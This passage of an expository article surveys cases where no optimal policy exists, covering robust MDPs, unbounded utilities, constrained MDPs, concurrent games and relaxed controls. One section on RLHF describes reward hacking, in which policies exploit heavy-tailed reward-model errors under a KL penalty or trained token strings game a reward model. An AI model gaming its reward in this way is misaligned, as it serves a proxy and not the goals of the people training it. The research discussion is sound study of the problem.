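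For the second half, Flesch and colleagues use an accumulation point of a sequence of weightings, the nth of which measures how often something happens among the multiples of 2ⁿ. A compactness argument shows that such a point exists. It is a weighting that, on any finite list of sets, infinitely many members of the sequence match to within any chosen tolerance.

Let policy n take the later reward in every pair that ends at a multiple of 2ⁿ, and the earlier reward in all other pairs. It earns 1 at every multiple of 2ⁿ, so it scores 1 on the second half of the weighting. It gives up the reward at a share 2/2ⁿ of the odd steps, so it scores 1 − 2/2ⁿ on the first half. Its value is the average of the two, 1 − 2^(−n). Policy 1 is worth 0.5, policy 2 0.75 and policy 10 0.999.

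No policy has a value of 1. Let W be the set of steps where a policy's expected reward is above one half. The policy can have a value of 1 only if each half of the weighting puts all its weight on W. The two rewards in a pair add up to 1, so if an even step is in W, the odd step before it is not. If W contains a positive share of the multiples of 2ⁿ for some n, it therefore misses a positive share of the odd steps, and the policy falls short on the first half. If W contains a zero share of the multiples of 2ⁿ for every n, then every weighting in the sequence gives W weight 0. The accumulation point does too, so the policy falls short on the second half. The argument uses expected rewards, so it also covers randomized policies.

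As n grows, policy n agrees for longer and longer with the policy that always takes the earlier reward. But that limiting policy gets nothing on the second half and is worth only 0.5, so the value is not upper semicontinuous.

The weighting also violates Neyman's condition. The multiples of 1,024 make up about 0.1 percent of all steps but have half of the total weight. Policy 2 already shows the effect on the ranking. Its running totals are 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and so on, while always taking the earlier reward gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. Yet policy 2 has a value of 0.75, and always taking the earlier reward has a value of only 0.5. Under the time value of money principle, always taking the earlier reward would be optimal, since no other policy's running total is ever ahead of it.

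### Half discounting and half averaging

Neyman's principle doesn't guarantee an exactly optimal policy if the near and distant future both count. Flesch and colleagues give an example that amounts to the workshop, except that the new machine earns 1.5 a step instead of 2. The objective is half discounted reward (with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) and half long-run average reward.

Never replacing the machine is the best policy under the discounted half alone, while every replacement date is optimal under the average alone. Under the mixture, replacing it at step n is worth 1.25 − 2^(−(n + 2)), and never replacing it is worth only 1. Waiting another step is therefore always better, provided the owner eventually replaces the machine, so there is no best date.

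Neyman considers mixtures like this useful for problems such as global warming, where both the foreseeable and the very distant future matter. He proves that, for any chosen ε, some policy is within ε of the optimum and stays that close if the weighting changes slightly. He argues that this is a better aim than exact optimality, because people can rarely specify their time preferences precisely. In an MDP, such a policy can use only the current state and date. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, proves a similar result for finite games between two opponents, although there a player may have to remember the history of play.

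### When the transition probabilities are uncertain

Blackwell's proof requires that the ranking of any two policies change only finitely often as the discount factor γ approaches 1. This can fail in a robust MDP, in which the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and scores each policy by its worst case. Grand-Clément and colleagues construct a robust MDP with finitely many states and actions but no Blackwell optimal policy. They attribute this to worst-case values that oscillate as γ approaches 1.

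In their example, the worst case can be chosen separately for each state and action. Sets that allow this are called sa-rectangular, and a weaker guarantee still holds for them. Some stationary deterministic policy has the best worst-case average, and for every positive ε, it comes within ε of the optimal reward per step at all discount factors close enough to 1. A Blackwell optimal policy exists if the set is "definable", meaning that the functions describing it are simple enough to prevent the oscillation. Grand-Clément and colleagues write that virtually all sa-rectangular sets used in practice are definable.

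Fewer guarantees hold if the worst-case probabilities for different actions in the same state can be chosen jointly. Then there may be no policy with the best worst-case average, and if there is one, it may need to randomize and depend on more than the current state. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proved that Blackwell optimal policies exist for another class of uncertainty sets, in which a few common factors determine the transition probabilities. That proof relies on a deterministic optimal policy, so it doesn't extend to the case above.

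The worst case may not exist either. In another example from Grand-Clément and colleagues, the agent has only one action. It leaves its starting state with probability α at each step and earns 0 until it does. It then enters either a state where it earns −1 at every step or one where it earns 0. The probability that it ends up in the −1 state is at most 1 − α. The worst average is therefore −0.9 if α is 0.1 and −0.99 if α is 0.01, but if α is 0 the agent never leaves and its average is 0. The average can get arbitrarily close to −1, but no transition probabilities in the set make it exactly −1.

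## What goes wrong when utility has no upper bound?

Suppose an agent may name any whole number and then receives that much utility. There is no best choice, because the next number up is always better. In the earlier game that paid 1 − 1/n, an agent could come within any chosen margin of the supremum. Here the supremum is infinite, so every number falls infinitely short of it and no choice is epsilon-optimal for any epsilon.

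Unbounded utility can also produce too many best policies. Choosing at random can help an agent reach an infinite supremum, because an average of infinitely many finite numbers can be infinite, but it doesn't help an agent reach a finite one.

### A stake that triples or vanishes

An agent starts with 1 unit of utility. It can stop and keep what it has, or flip a fair coin. Heads triples its utility, while tails reduces it to zero and ends the game.

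Each flip multiplies the expected stake by 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so a policy of stopping after n flips has an expected value of 1.5ⁿ. For ten flips that is 57.7, although the agent leaves with nothing in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. Because one more flip always raises the expected value, an agent that chooses the better action every time keeps flipping until tails comes up and it loses everything, which happens with probability 1.

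Now suppose the agent stops with probability 1/3 before each flip. The probability that it picks n flips as its limit is (1/3) × (2/3)ⁿ, and a limit of n flips is worth (3/2)ⁿ. The product is 1/3 for every n, so the expected utility is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. The St. Petersburg game, a classic gambling puzzle, has the same structure. It pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and each possible payoff adds $1 to the expectation.

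This stopping rule reaches the infinite supremum, so it is formally a maximizer, and so is stopping with any smaller positive probability. An agent that stops with probability 1/3 leaves with something half the time, and one that stops with probability 1/100 does so about 2 percent of the time, but both have infinite expected utility. So does a gamble that gives a one-in-a-million chance of playing by either rule and otherwise a large finite loss. If every available action leaves some chance of playing by such a rule, and none risks an infinite expected loss, every action is optimal.

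Russell and Isaacs (2020) argue in *Infinite Prospects* that no finer scale of infinite numbers can break these ties. They imagine Lin, who values each extra dollar equally and prefers any option that is sure to be at least as good as another and might be better. To her, a St. Petersburg ticket is worth more than any finite sum. But the ticket always pays a finite sum, so any outcome better than every finite sum is better than the ticket. No certain outcome can therefore be worth exactly as much as the ticket, whatever kind of number measures its utility.

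Lin's preferences also lead her into a bad plan. She owns ticket A, and a stranger offers her $100 to swap it for ticket B, which is for an identical game with a different coin. Making the swap requires a $50 trip, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid $16. Ticket A is still worth more to her than the $116 she would get by swapping, or any other finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever B had paid, so her plan was certain to turn out worse than staying at home.

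### Good bets that add up to a sure loss

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee described a set of bets that each look good but together guarantee a loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents them with a stranger who will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Before the first toss, the stranger offers an infinite list of bets on which toss that will be.

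| Bet | Loss | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails comes on toss 1 | $9 if tails comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails comes on toss 2 | $21 if tails comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails comes on toss 3 | $45 if tails comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

A bet is void in all other cases. From the second bet on, a gain is half as likely as a loss but more than twice as large, so every bet is favorable. Yet anyone who accepts them all loses exactly $1. If tails comes on toss 3, for example, bet 3 wins $21, bet 4 loses $22 and the others are void. If tails never comes, bet 1 loses $1.

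The expected gains of the separate bets add up to $2, while the combined bet is worth −$1. The expected total always equals the sum of the expected gains when there are finitely many bets, but the two can differ when there are infinitely many bets with growing stakes.

Someone who accepts only the first ten bets has an expected gain of $1.999, with a 1-in-1,024 chance of winning $3,069 and a 99.8 percent chance of losing $1. Each further bet raises the expected gain slightly, but accepting all of them guarantees a loss. The value drops in the limit, as it did for the button whose reward grows with waiting. Arntzenius and colleagues connect such cases to whether an agent can bind itself in advance. If utility is bounded, the problem can't arise in this form, because the stakes can't keep doubling.

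### Priors that include every computable world

An agent's expected utility can diverge even if nobody offers it a St. Petersburg game. It diverges if the agent considers such games possible and doesn't assign low enough probabilities to the large ones.

Agents like AIXI use a prior over computable environments that gives more weight to those that a shorter program can describe. A program that is one bit longer gets about half the weight. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc proves that under such a prior, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

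A simplified argument shows why. Suppose utility is computable and has no upper bound. For any number m, a program can search through possible outcomes until it finds one with a utility of at least 2ᵐ, and then produce it. These programs differ only in m, which takes roughly 2 log₂ m bits to write down, so their weights shrink only about as fast as 1/m² while the utilities grow as 2ᵐ. At m = 100, utility times weight is about 10²⁶ times a constant, and it keeps growing with m. The programs can also ignore what the agent does, so the sum of these products diverges for every policy. Evidence doesn't prevent this, because a slightly longer program can first reproduce everything the agent has observed. De Blanc's proof uses a function that grows faster than any computable one, similar to the "Busy Beaver" numbers.

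De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, concludes that an agent with such a prior and an unbounded, computable utility function of its perceptions has "no way to choose between policies using expected utility". He lists four possible changes. Utility could depend on something other than perceptions, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. The utility function could be uncomputable, and he gives an example of one that is unbounded but has finite expectations. The agent could consider fewer environments. Or its utility could be bounded, which he calls perhaps the simplest approach.

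### Contradictions without a utility function

Paul Christiano shows in *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* that the problems arise even without multiplying utilities by probabilities. He assumes only that the agent prefers some lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) to others, not that it has a utility function.

His first result says that three conditions contradict each other:

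- The agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- There is a baseline outcome and an endless sequence of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last. The agent would give up any prize for a fair coin toss between the next prize and the baseline.
- If the agent prefers each lottery in one list to the matching lottery in another, it prefers a mixture of the first list to the same mixture of the second, even if the lists are infinite.

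Let lottery L give the baseline with probability 1/2, the first prize with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/8 and so on. Replace each outcome with a coin toss between the baseline and the next prize up, which the agent prefers to that outcome. By the third condition, the agent prefers the new lottery to L. But the new lottery gives the first prize with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, the second with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 and so on, and the baseline the rest of the time. This is the same lottery as L, so the agent prefers L to itself.

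The second result needs a weaker condition on mixtures but assumes that outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Take outcomes worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. They contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875 and so on to the expectation. If we pair them from the start, the sums are −0.25, −0.5625 and so on, all negative, so the lottery is a mixture of lotteries that are each worse than nothing. If we leave the first outcome alone and pair the rest, we get 0.5, 0.375, 0.84375 and so on, all positive, so the same lottery is also a mixture of lotteries that are each better than nothing. An agent that judges a mixture by its parts must therefore rank this lottery both below and above nothing.

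Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities. The agent could also ignore probabilities below some threshold, but mixing lotteries could then push an outcome's probability below that threshold and reverse a preference. He suggests that someone committed to unbounded utilities give up preferences over lotteries altogether, along with the use of probabilities to describe uncertainty.

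Some commenters on his post question whether the agent needs preferences over infinite mixtures. One points out that utility can be unbounded as long as extreme outcomes are unlikely enough for expectations to converge, but de Blanc's theorem means that a prior based only on program length doesn't make them unlikely enough. Christiano adds that a realistic agent who thinks unbounded utilities are possible should assign some probability to facing a St. Petersburg game.

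### The price of a bound

A bound on utility removes all of these contradictions, but it also changes what the agent wants. Suppose an agent's utility for n years of good life is n/(n + 100), which can never reach 1. A life of 9,900 years has a utility of 0.99. The agent would refuse to trade that life for a 99 percent chance of a trillion years and a 1 percent chance of immediate death, which has a utility of 0, and offering more years would not change its choice. A different formula would move the point where this happens, but every bounded utility function has outcomes so close to its upper limit that the agent won't take even a small risk for any improvement, however large.

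Some people say their preferences aren't bounded. Someone replying to McGee, quoted in the discussion of Christiano's post, objects that "the utility function is not up for grabs" and professes to love life "without limit or upper bound". If utility expresses what someone wants, the inconvenience of an unbounded function is a poor reason to want something else. Arntzenius and colleagues call a ban on unbounded utility, along with similar restrictions on decision theory, a "craven line of retreat", to use only as a last resort. They think a sure loss from infinitely many bets doesn't show that the person who accepted them has unreasonable preferences.

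The case against unbounded utility is that it makes an agent reckless. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes an argument by the economist Robert Aumann that if utility is unbounded, then for any probability, however small, there is some prize so good that one should give up a long and happy life for that probability of winning it. Such an agent would accept near-certain death. But an agent with bounded utility turns down a 99 percent chance of a trillion years. Someone who finds both choices absurd can't avoid both while maximizing expected utility, because a utility function either has an upper bound or doesn't.

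### Heavy-tailed rewards under a KL penalty

Developers of language models face a version of this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns from human judgments to score texts, and the developers train the language model to write texts with high scores. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they also penalize the language model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the same model before this training.

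The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and a reference distribution Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. It is 0 if P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. Raising the probability of an event from 1 percent to 10 percent, with everything else in proportion, costs 0.14 nats. Training then maximizes the expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

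*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail if rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Suppose that under the reference policy, the probability of a reward above x is x^(−2) for every x from 1 up. The average reward is then 2. Choose a large x, and let a new policy raise the probability of exceeding it from x^(−2) to δ = 1/(log x)², keeping everything else in proportion. The divergence is

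δ log(δx²) + (1 − δ) log((1 − δ)/(1 − x^(−2))).

The first term is at most 2δ log x because δ is below 1, and this bound equals 2/(log x). The second term is negative because δ is larger than x^(−2). The average reward is at least δx. As x grows, the sum of the two terms therefore shrinks to zero while the average reward grows without limit.

For x equal to one million, the penalty is at most β times 0.145 nats and the average reward is above 5,000. For x = e^100, δ is 1/10,000, the penalty is at most β times 0.02 nats, and the average reward is above 10^39. Even if β is a billion, that penalty is at most 20 million. For any β and any finite score, some policy of this kind scores higher, so no policy with a finite score maximizes the penalized objective.

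As in the coin game, a random mixture can reach an infinite value. Suppose policy k uses x = e^(100k) and the agent follows it with probability 2^(−k). The mixture's expected reward is infinite, but its divergence is at most 0.02 nats, because the divergence of a mixture is at most the average of the divergences. Many other mixtures have the same property, so they all tie.

Kwa and colleagues prove that with light tails, however, a limit on the divergence also limits the average reward. Suppose the tail is exponential, so that the probability of a reward above x is e^(−x). Raising the probability of a reward above 100 to 1/10,000 then requires a divergence of about 0.009 nats and adds only about 0.01 to the average reward.

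Suppose the reward is the sum of true utility and an error, and only the error is heavy-tailed. Together, the results above imply that a policy can then earn an enormous reward from a divergence too small to change its true utility much. For example, if utility is normally distributed under the reference policy with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise its average by at most 0.2. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They note that other kinds of policies also score highly, so the outcome in practice depends on how training proceeds.

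### The tails of real reward models

A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards are bounded and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In practice, the tail matters over the range of rewards that training can reach.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 random strings of tokens (the pieces of text that language models process), and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for the chat model's texts looked roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were light-tailed.

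They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The chat model was so unlikely to write the best one that using it in 1 percent of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, but they couldn't search all possible strings.

A light-tailed error isn't enough on its own, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is also independent of true utility, and utility is unbounded, weakening the penalty makes expected utility grow without limit. They think real errors probably aren't independent, which may be why training on a reward model can lower true quality even though the model's scores look light-tailed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and finds that when the goal is light-tailed and the error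 is heavy-tailed, pushing the measure up can drive the goal's expected value to zero, and faster when the error's tail is less heavy.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows how an error that depends on quality can do harm without heavy tails. It studies a simpler way to use a reward model, sampling N answers and submitting the one with the highest score. Across several recent reward models, correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In those cases, if both sets of scores are normally distributed, the highest-scoring answer tends to be correct when N is small but wrong when N is very large.

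For one reward model on school math problems, correct answers had a mean score of −2.8 with a variance of 0.49, and wrong answers had a mean of −4 with a variance of 1.4. The means differ by 1.2 and the standard deviations by 0.483, so Yano and colleagues' rough formula puts the crossover at exp(1.2² / (2 × 0.483²)), or about 22 answers.

The tail of the reward distribution can also get heavier during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, write that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a policy to find token strings that exploit one of these models, the rewards it earned under a KL penalty became more heavy-tailed. The policy's score from a second reward model, not used in training, first rose and then fell.

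Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. For the policy with x = e^100, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 182 nats, while the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats. They prove that a cap on the Rényi divergence limits the gain in expected reward for tails that fall like exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This result covers many heavy tails, though not x^(−2).

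The guarantee depends on utility having an upper bound. If θ is 1/2, moving the whole distribution above 10^12 adds a million nats to either divergence and about 10^12 to the reward, so the objective is still unbounded with a fixed penalty per nat. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed penalty in their experiments, where the second model's score leveled off under Rényi divergence instead of falling.

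Developers can also bound the reward itself, for example by clipping it to a fixed interval. A KL penalty then gives a unique best policy. Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent that trades stocks for a clipped profit receives the same reward whether a loss is just beyond the limit or large enough to bankrupt its owner.

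## How can a bounded objective still lack a best policy?

Bounded rewards rule out infinite values, but they don't guarantee a best policy, even with finitely many states and actions. A constraint can make the set of permitted policies non-compact, so the extreme value theorem doesn't apply. An opponent can also make the value drop at the limit of a sequence of policies.

### A task with no deadline

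Suppose an agent must reach a target with probability 1. At each step it can go to the target, which costs 1, or wait, which costs 0. It should minimize its expected discounted cost, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. If it waits n steps before going, its cost is 0.9ⁿ, which is 1 for n = 0, about 0.35 for n = 10 and less than 0.01 for n = 44. Never going costs 0 but breaks the constraint. Every permitted policy eventually goes to the target, so its cost is positive. The infimum (greatest lower bound) of the permitted costs is 0, but no permitted policy attains it.

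The constraint excludes waiting forever, which is the limit of waiting longer and longer, so the permitted policies aren't a compact set. The same was true under the contract that forced the workshop's owner to replace the machine eventually.

*On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (Savas, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show that such problems may have no optimal policy. This can happen because the cost is discounted but the constraint is not. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) notes that if both are discounted, an optimal policy exists whenever any policy meets the constraint, though it may have to randomize. For example, the agent could receive a prize of 1 when it goes, and the constraint could require the prize's expected discounted value to be at least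 0.5. The agent pays its cost of 1 at the same moment, so every permitted policy has an expected discounted cost of at least 0.5, and a policy that randomizes between waiting 6 and 7 steps can cost exactly that.

Free waiting isn't essential to the example. If each step of waiting costs w, going after n steps costs

w/(1 − γ) + γⁿ(1 − w/(1 − γ)).

The total discounted cost falls with every further delay if the waiting cost per step, w, is below 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With w = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the total falls from 1 toward 0.5 as the delay grows but never reaches 0.5, so no permitted policy is best. If w is above 1 − γ, going immediately is best, and if they are equal, every permitted policy ties.

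Savas and colleagues give a test for whether an optimal policy exists:

1. Find the highest probability of reaching the target from each state, and discard every action that lowers it.
2. Ignore the constraint, find the lowest discounted cost that the remaining actions allow from each state, and discard every action that raises it.
3. Find the highest probability of reaching the target with the actions that are left. An optimal policy exists exactly when this probability, from the starting state, is the same as in step 1.

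Each step can be done with a linear program or a similarly fast calculation. When waiting is free, step 1 keeps both actions, because waiting once doesn't lower the chance of arriving later. Step 2 then discards going, and step 3 gives a probability of 0 instead of 1, so there is no optimal policy. With a waiting cost of 0.2, step 2 discards waiting instead, and going at once passes the test.

When the test fails, Savas and colleagues construct a near-optimal policy by taking the lowest-cost policy from step 2 and moving a little probability to every other action left after step 1. The agent then can't avoid the target forever if the target is still reachable. The extra cost shrinks to zero as the moved probability does, so the method works for any positive ε.

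In the example, an agent that goes with probability δ at each step loses δ/(0.1 + 0.9δ). Keeping the loss below 0.01 requires a δ of about 0.001, so the agent waits 999 steps on average. Waiting exactly 44 steps and then going loses about the same amount, but the agent needs a clock to do it.

The construction also shows that the constraint doesn't raise the infimum above the lowest cost found in step 2. An agent that must eventually reach the target can bring its cost arbitrarily close to that of an agent that never goes there.

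### The hide-or-run game

Even without a constraint, a player facing an opponent may have no best policy. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) gives an example called the hide-or-run game, adapted from work by Kumar and Shiau. A runner hiding behind a small hill wants to get home, and the opponent has one snowball. In each round, the runner chooses to hide or run at the same time as the opponent chooses to wait or throw.

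| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Runner hides | another round | runner gets home |
| Runner runs | runner gets home | runner loses |

If the runner hides forever and the opponent waits forever, the runner never gets home, which also counts as a loss.

Suppose the runner runs with probability p in each round. An opponent who throws in round k scores a hit only if the runner hid in the first k − 1 rounds and runs in round k. This has probability p(1 − p)^(k−1), which is at most p. If the opponent never throws, the runner gets home with probability 1. The runner therefore wins with probability at least 1 − p against any opponent, and can bring that probability as close to 1 as desired by choosing a small enough positive p.

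No strategy guarantees a win with probability 1. If the player never runs while the opponent waits, an opponent who waits forever defeats them. Otherwise, there is a first round in which the player runs with positive probability, and an opponent who throws in that round wins with that probability. In the worst case, a player who runs with probability p in each round wins with probability 1 − p if p is positive, but with probability 0 if p is 0. The limiting strategy, p = 0, is therefore available, but its value is 0 even though the values approach 1 as p shrinks.

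A safer strategy takes longer. If the opponent keeps waiting, a runner who runs with probability p in each round needs 1/p rounds on average. With a deadline of n rounds, the best probability of winning the runner can guarantee is n/(n + 1). The runner achieves this by choosing with equal probability among n + 1 plans, which are to run in one of the n rounds or not to run at all. An opponent who throws in a given round wins only if the runner chose that round, and an opponent who never throws wins only if the runner chose not to run. The runner can't do better, because the opponent can randomize in the same way and have a 1/(n + 1) chance of matching whatever the runner does.

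A guarantee of 99 percent therefore takes 99 rounds, and a guarantee of 99.9999 percent takes 999,999. Without a deadline, a guarantee of 100 percent would require the runner to be certain to run at some point but to have zero probability of running in any particular round. No ordinary probability distribution over the rounds has this property.

An algorithm that calculates these numbers can stop too early. Value iteration, a standard method for such games, calculates the best guarantee for one round, then two, then three, which gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Programs usually stop when two consecutive results are close. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the program would stop at about 0.99, although the value is 1. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) proposes also calculating upper bounds that converge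 to the value, and stopping when the upper and lower bounds are close.

The failure depends on the players choosing simultaneously. De Alfaro and colleagues point out that in an MDP with finitely many states, an agent that can reach a target with probability arbitrarily close to 1 can also reach it with probability 1. According to *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022), finite games in which the players take turns also always have optimal strategies, though games with infinitely many states may not.

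Simultaneous choices don't always cause the failure. In each round of another game from de Alfaro and colleagues, one player throws a snowball at one of two windows, and the other must stand behind one of them. If the thrower picks the window by coin toss, each throw has a one-half chance of hitting, so the thrower eventually hits with probability 1.

Grobelna and colleagues consider a slippery version of hide-or-run. If the runner runs and the opponent waits, the runner gets home, stays in place, or falls and loses, each with probability 1/3. They write that the value is 0.5 and that no strategy attains it, but running with probability 0.3 in each round attains it. With this strategy, the runner is equally likely to get home or fall if the opponent waits forever, and wins with probability 0.7 if the opponent throws while the runner is still behind the hill. Throwing therefore only helps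 the runner, and running with a smaller probability no longer improves the guarantee.

*Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (2021) shows how to find the states of a finite game from which an optimal strategy exists. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024) prove in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* that a single strategy without memory is optimal from all of those states.

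When no optimal strategy exists, even a modest guarantee can take extremely long to achieve. In *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience*, Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen link seven games like hide-or-run into one, in which Dante has to climb seven terraces to reach Paradise. Each day Lucifer hides a penny, and Dante guesses whether it is heads or tails up. A correct guess takes him up one terrace. If he wrongly guesses heads, he goes back to the first terrace, and if he wrongly guesses tails, he loses forever.

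Dante can reach Paradise with probability as close to 1 as he likes. But any strategy that guarantees him a 3/4 chance of getting there lets Lucifer keep him on the terraces for about 10^25 years. In one strategy that Hansen and colleagues give, Dante guesses tails on the first terrace with probability (1/4)^64, or about 3 × 10^(−39).

### Switching faster and faster

In optimal control, which deals with systems that move continuously, a best policy can be missing without a constraint like the one above or an opponent. Suppose a controller chooses the slope x′ of a path x(t) for times t from 0 to 1. The path starts at x(0) = 0, and the controller minimizes

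∫ ((x′² − 1)² + x²) dt.

The first term is zero when the slope is 1 or −1, and the second is zero when the path is at 0. No path has a total score of 0, because it would have to stay at 0 the whole time, and then its slope would be 0 and the first term would give it a score of 1.

A sawtooth path can score as close to zero as desired. With n equal teeth and slopes of 1 and −1, the first term is always zero and each tooth rises to a height of 1/(2n). The integral of x² over one tooth is 2 × (1/(2n))³/3 = 1/(12n³), so n teeth score 1/(12n²). One tooth scores 0.083, ten score 0.00083 and a hundred score 0.0000083.

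As n grows, the paths converge to the flat path, where the score jumps up to 1. Limiting the slope to values between −1 and 1 keeps every path's score at or below 4/3, but it still allows the sawtooth paths, so there is still no best path.

*A New Approach to Variational Problems with Multiple Scales* (Alberti and Müller, 2001) studies this objective for paths that repeat with period 1. The objective has no best path, but without the term x² it would have infinitely many, because every sawtooth with slopes of 1 and −1 would score 0. Keeping x² and adding a small penalty ε²(x″)² for sharp bends makes best paths exist again. They look like sawtooths with rounded corners, and their teeth are about 5 × ε^(1/3) wide, or about 0.05 for ε = 10^(−6). The tooth width depends on the penalty even though the penalty hardly changes the score.

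### Relaxed controls

Mathematicians often add such a missing limit to the set of policies. A relaxed control specifies a probability distribution over control values at each moment instead of a single value. The path's velocity is the average of the velocities those values would produce, and the score uses the average of their costs. *Optimization on linear matrix inequalities for polynomial systems control* (Henrion, 2013) includes a worked example that differs from the sawtooth problem mainly in using x⁴ instead of x².

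In the sawtooth problem, suppose the distribution gives the slopes 1 and −1 probability one half each. The average slope is 0, so the path stays at 0 and the second term is zero. The first term is zero for both slopes, so the score is 0. An ordinary control with slope 0 produces the same path but scores 1, because (0² − 1)² = 1. The score of a relaxed control therefore depends on the distribution of slopes as well as the path.

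*On the relaxed mean-field stochastic control problem* (2017) requires a relaxation to have the same optimal value as the original problem and to have an optimal solution. The distributions, known as Young measures after L. C. Young, help meet both requirements. Alberti and Müller restate a theorem that if the control values come from a compact set, the set of Young measures is compact, and ordinary controls come arbitrarily close to every measure in it.

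Physically, each probability in a relaxed control is the share of time spent at a particular value. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Optimal sliding regime* describes a control that spends half of every interval, however short, at 1 and the other half at −1. No ordinary function of time can do this, and no real motor or valve can switch infinitely often. The relaxed optimum gives the score that a real controller approaches as its switching gets faster.

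The half-and-half control is therefore different from a single coin toss. A controller that tosses a coin once and keeps the slope at 1 or −1 scores 1/3. Tossing a new coin at the start of each of 100 equal intervals lowers the average score to about 0.005, but the path still drifts away from 0. Alternating between the two slopes over the same intervals produces 50 teeth and scores 0.00003.

A relaxation can also change the optimal value. Suppose the sawtooth problem required the path to stay exactly at 0. The only ordinary control that does so has slope 0 and scores 1, so the best ordinary score is 1. The half-and-half relaxed control also keeps the path at 0 but scores 0. No permitted ordinary control comes close to that score, because every sawtooth leaves 0.

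Henrion calls examples with such a gap contrived and assumes there is none. *Young measure relaxation gaps for controllable systems with smooth state constraints* (2025) proves that gaps can occur even when the state constraints are smooth. An engineer therefore has to check that permitted controls can approximate a relaxed solution before using it. Gurman and Ni describe ways to correct the approximating controls so that each strictly satisfies the problem's restrictions.

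### Enlarging or shrinking the set of policies

Adding the missing limiting policy can defeat the purpose of the specification. If an agent that must reach a target is also allowed to wait forever, its best policy is to do so at a cost of 0, and it never reaches the target. Adding limiting policies doesn't help in hide-or-run, because the limiting strategy of always hiding is already available.

Enlarging the set of allowed policies can also improve the optimal value. In an example from Wagner and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is or leave, and leaving takes it to a goal or a hazard with equal probability. It must avoid the hazard with a probability of at least 0.9. A policy that leaves with the same positive probability at every step eventually leaves for certain, so it reaches the hazard half the time. The best policy that depends only on the current state therefore never leaves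 and never reaches the goal. If the agent may toss a biased coin at the start and remember the result, it can leave with probability 0.2, reaching the goal and the hazard with probability 0.1 each.

*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) studies a similar effect in problems with two sets of targets, where an optimal policy may have to switch to a different rule once the agent has reached one of the sets. If the state records which targets the agent has reached, the agent needs no other memory to act optimally.

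Shrinking the set of policies can guarantee a best one, but that policy may be much worse than the ones removed. For example, there are only finitely many stationary deterministic policies, so one of the permitted ones must be best. In the waiting problem, the only permitted policy of this kind goes at once and has a loss of 1, while waiting 44 steps gives a loss of less than 0.01.

The best policy in a finite set can also be hard to find. Savas and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a deterministic policy of this kind can reach the target with the highest possible probability while keeping the cost below a given level, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

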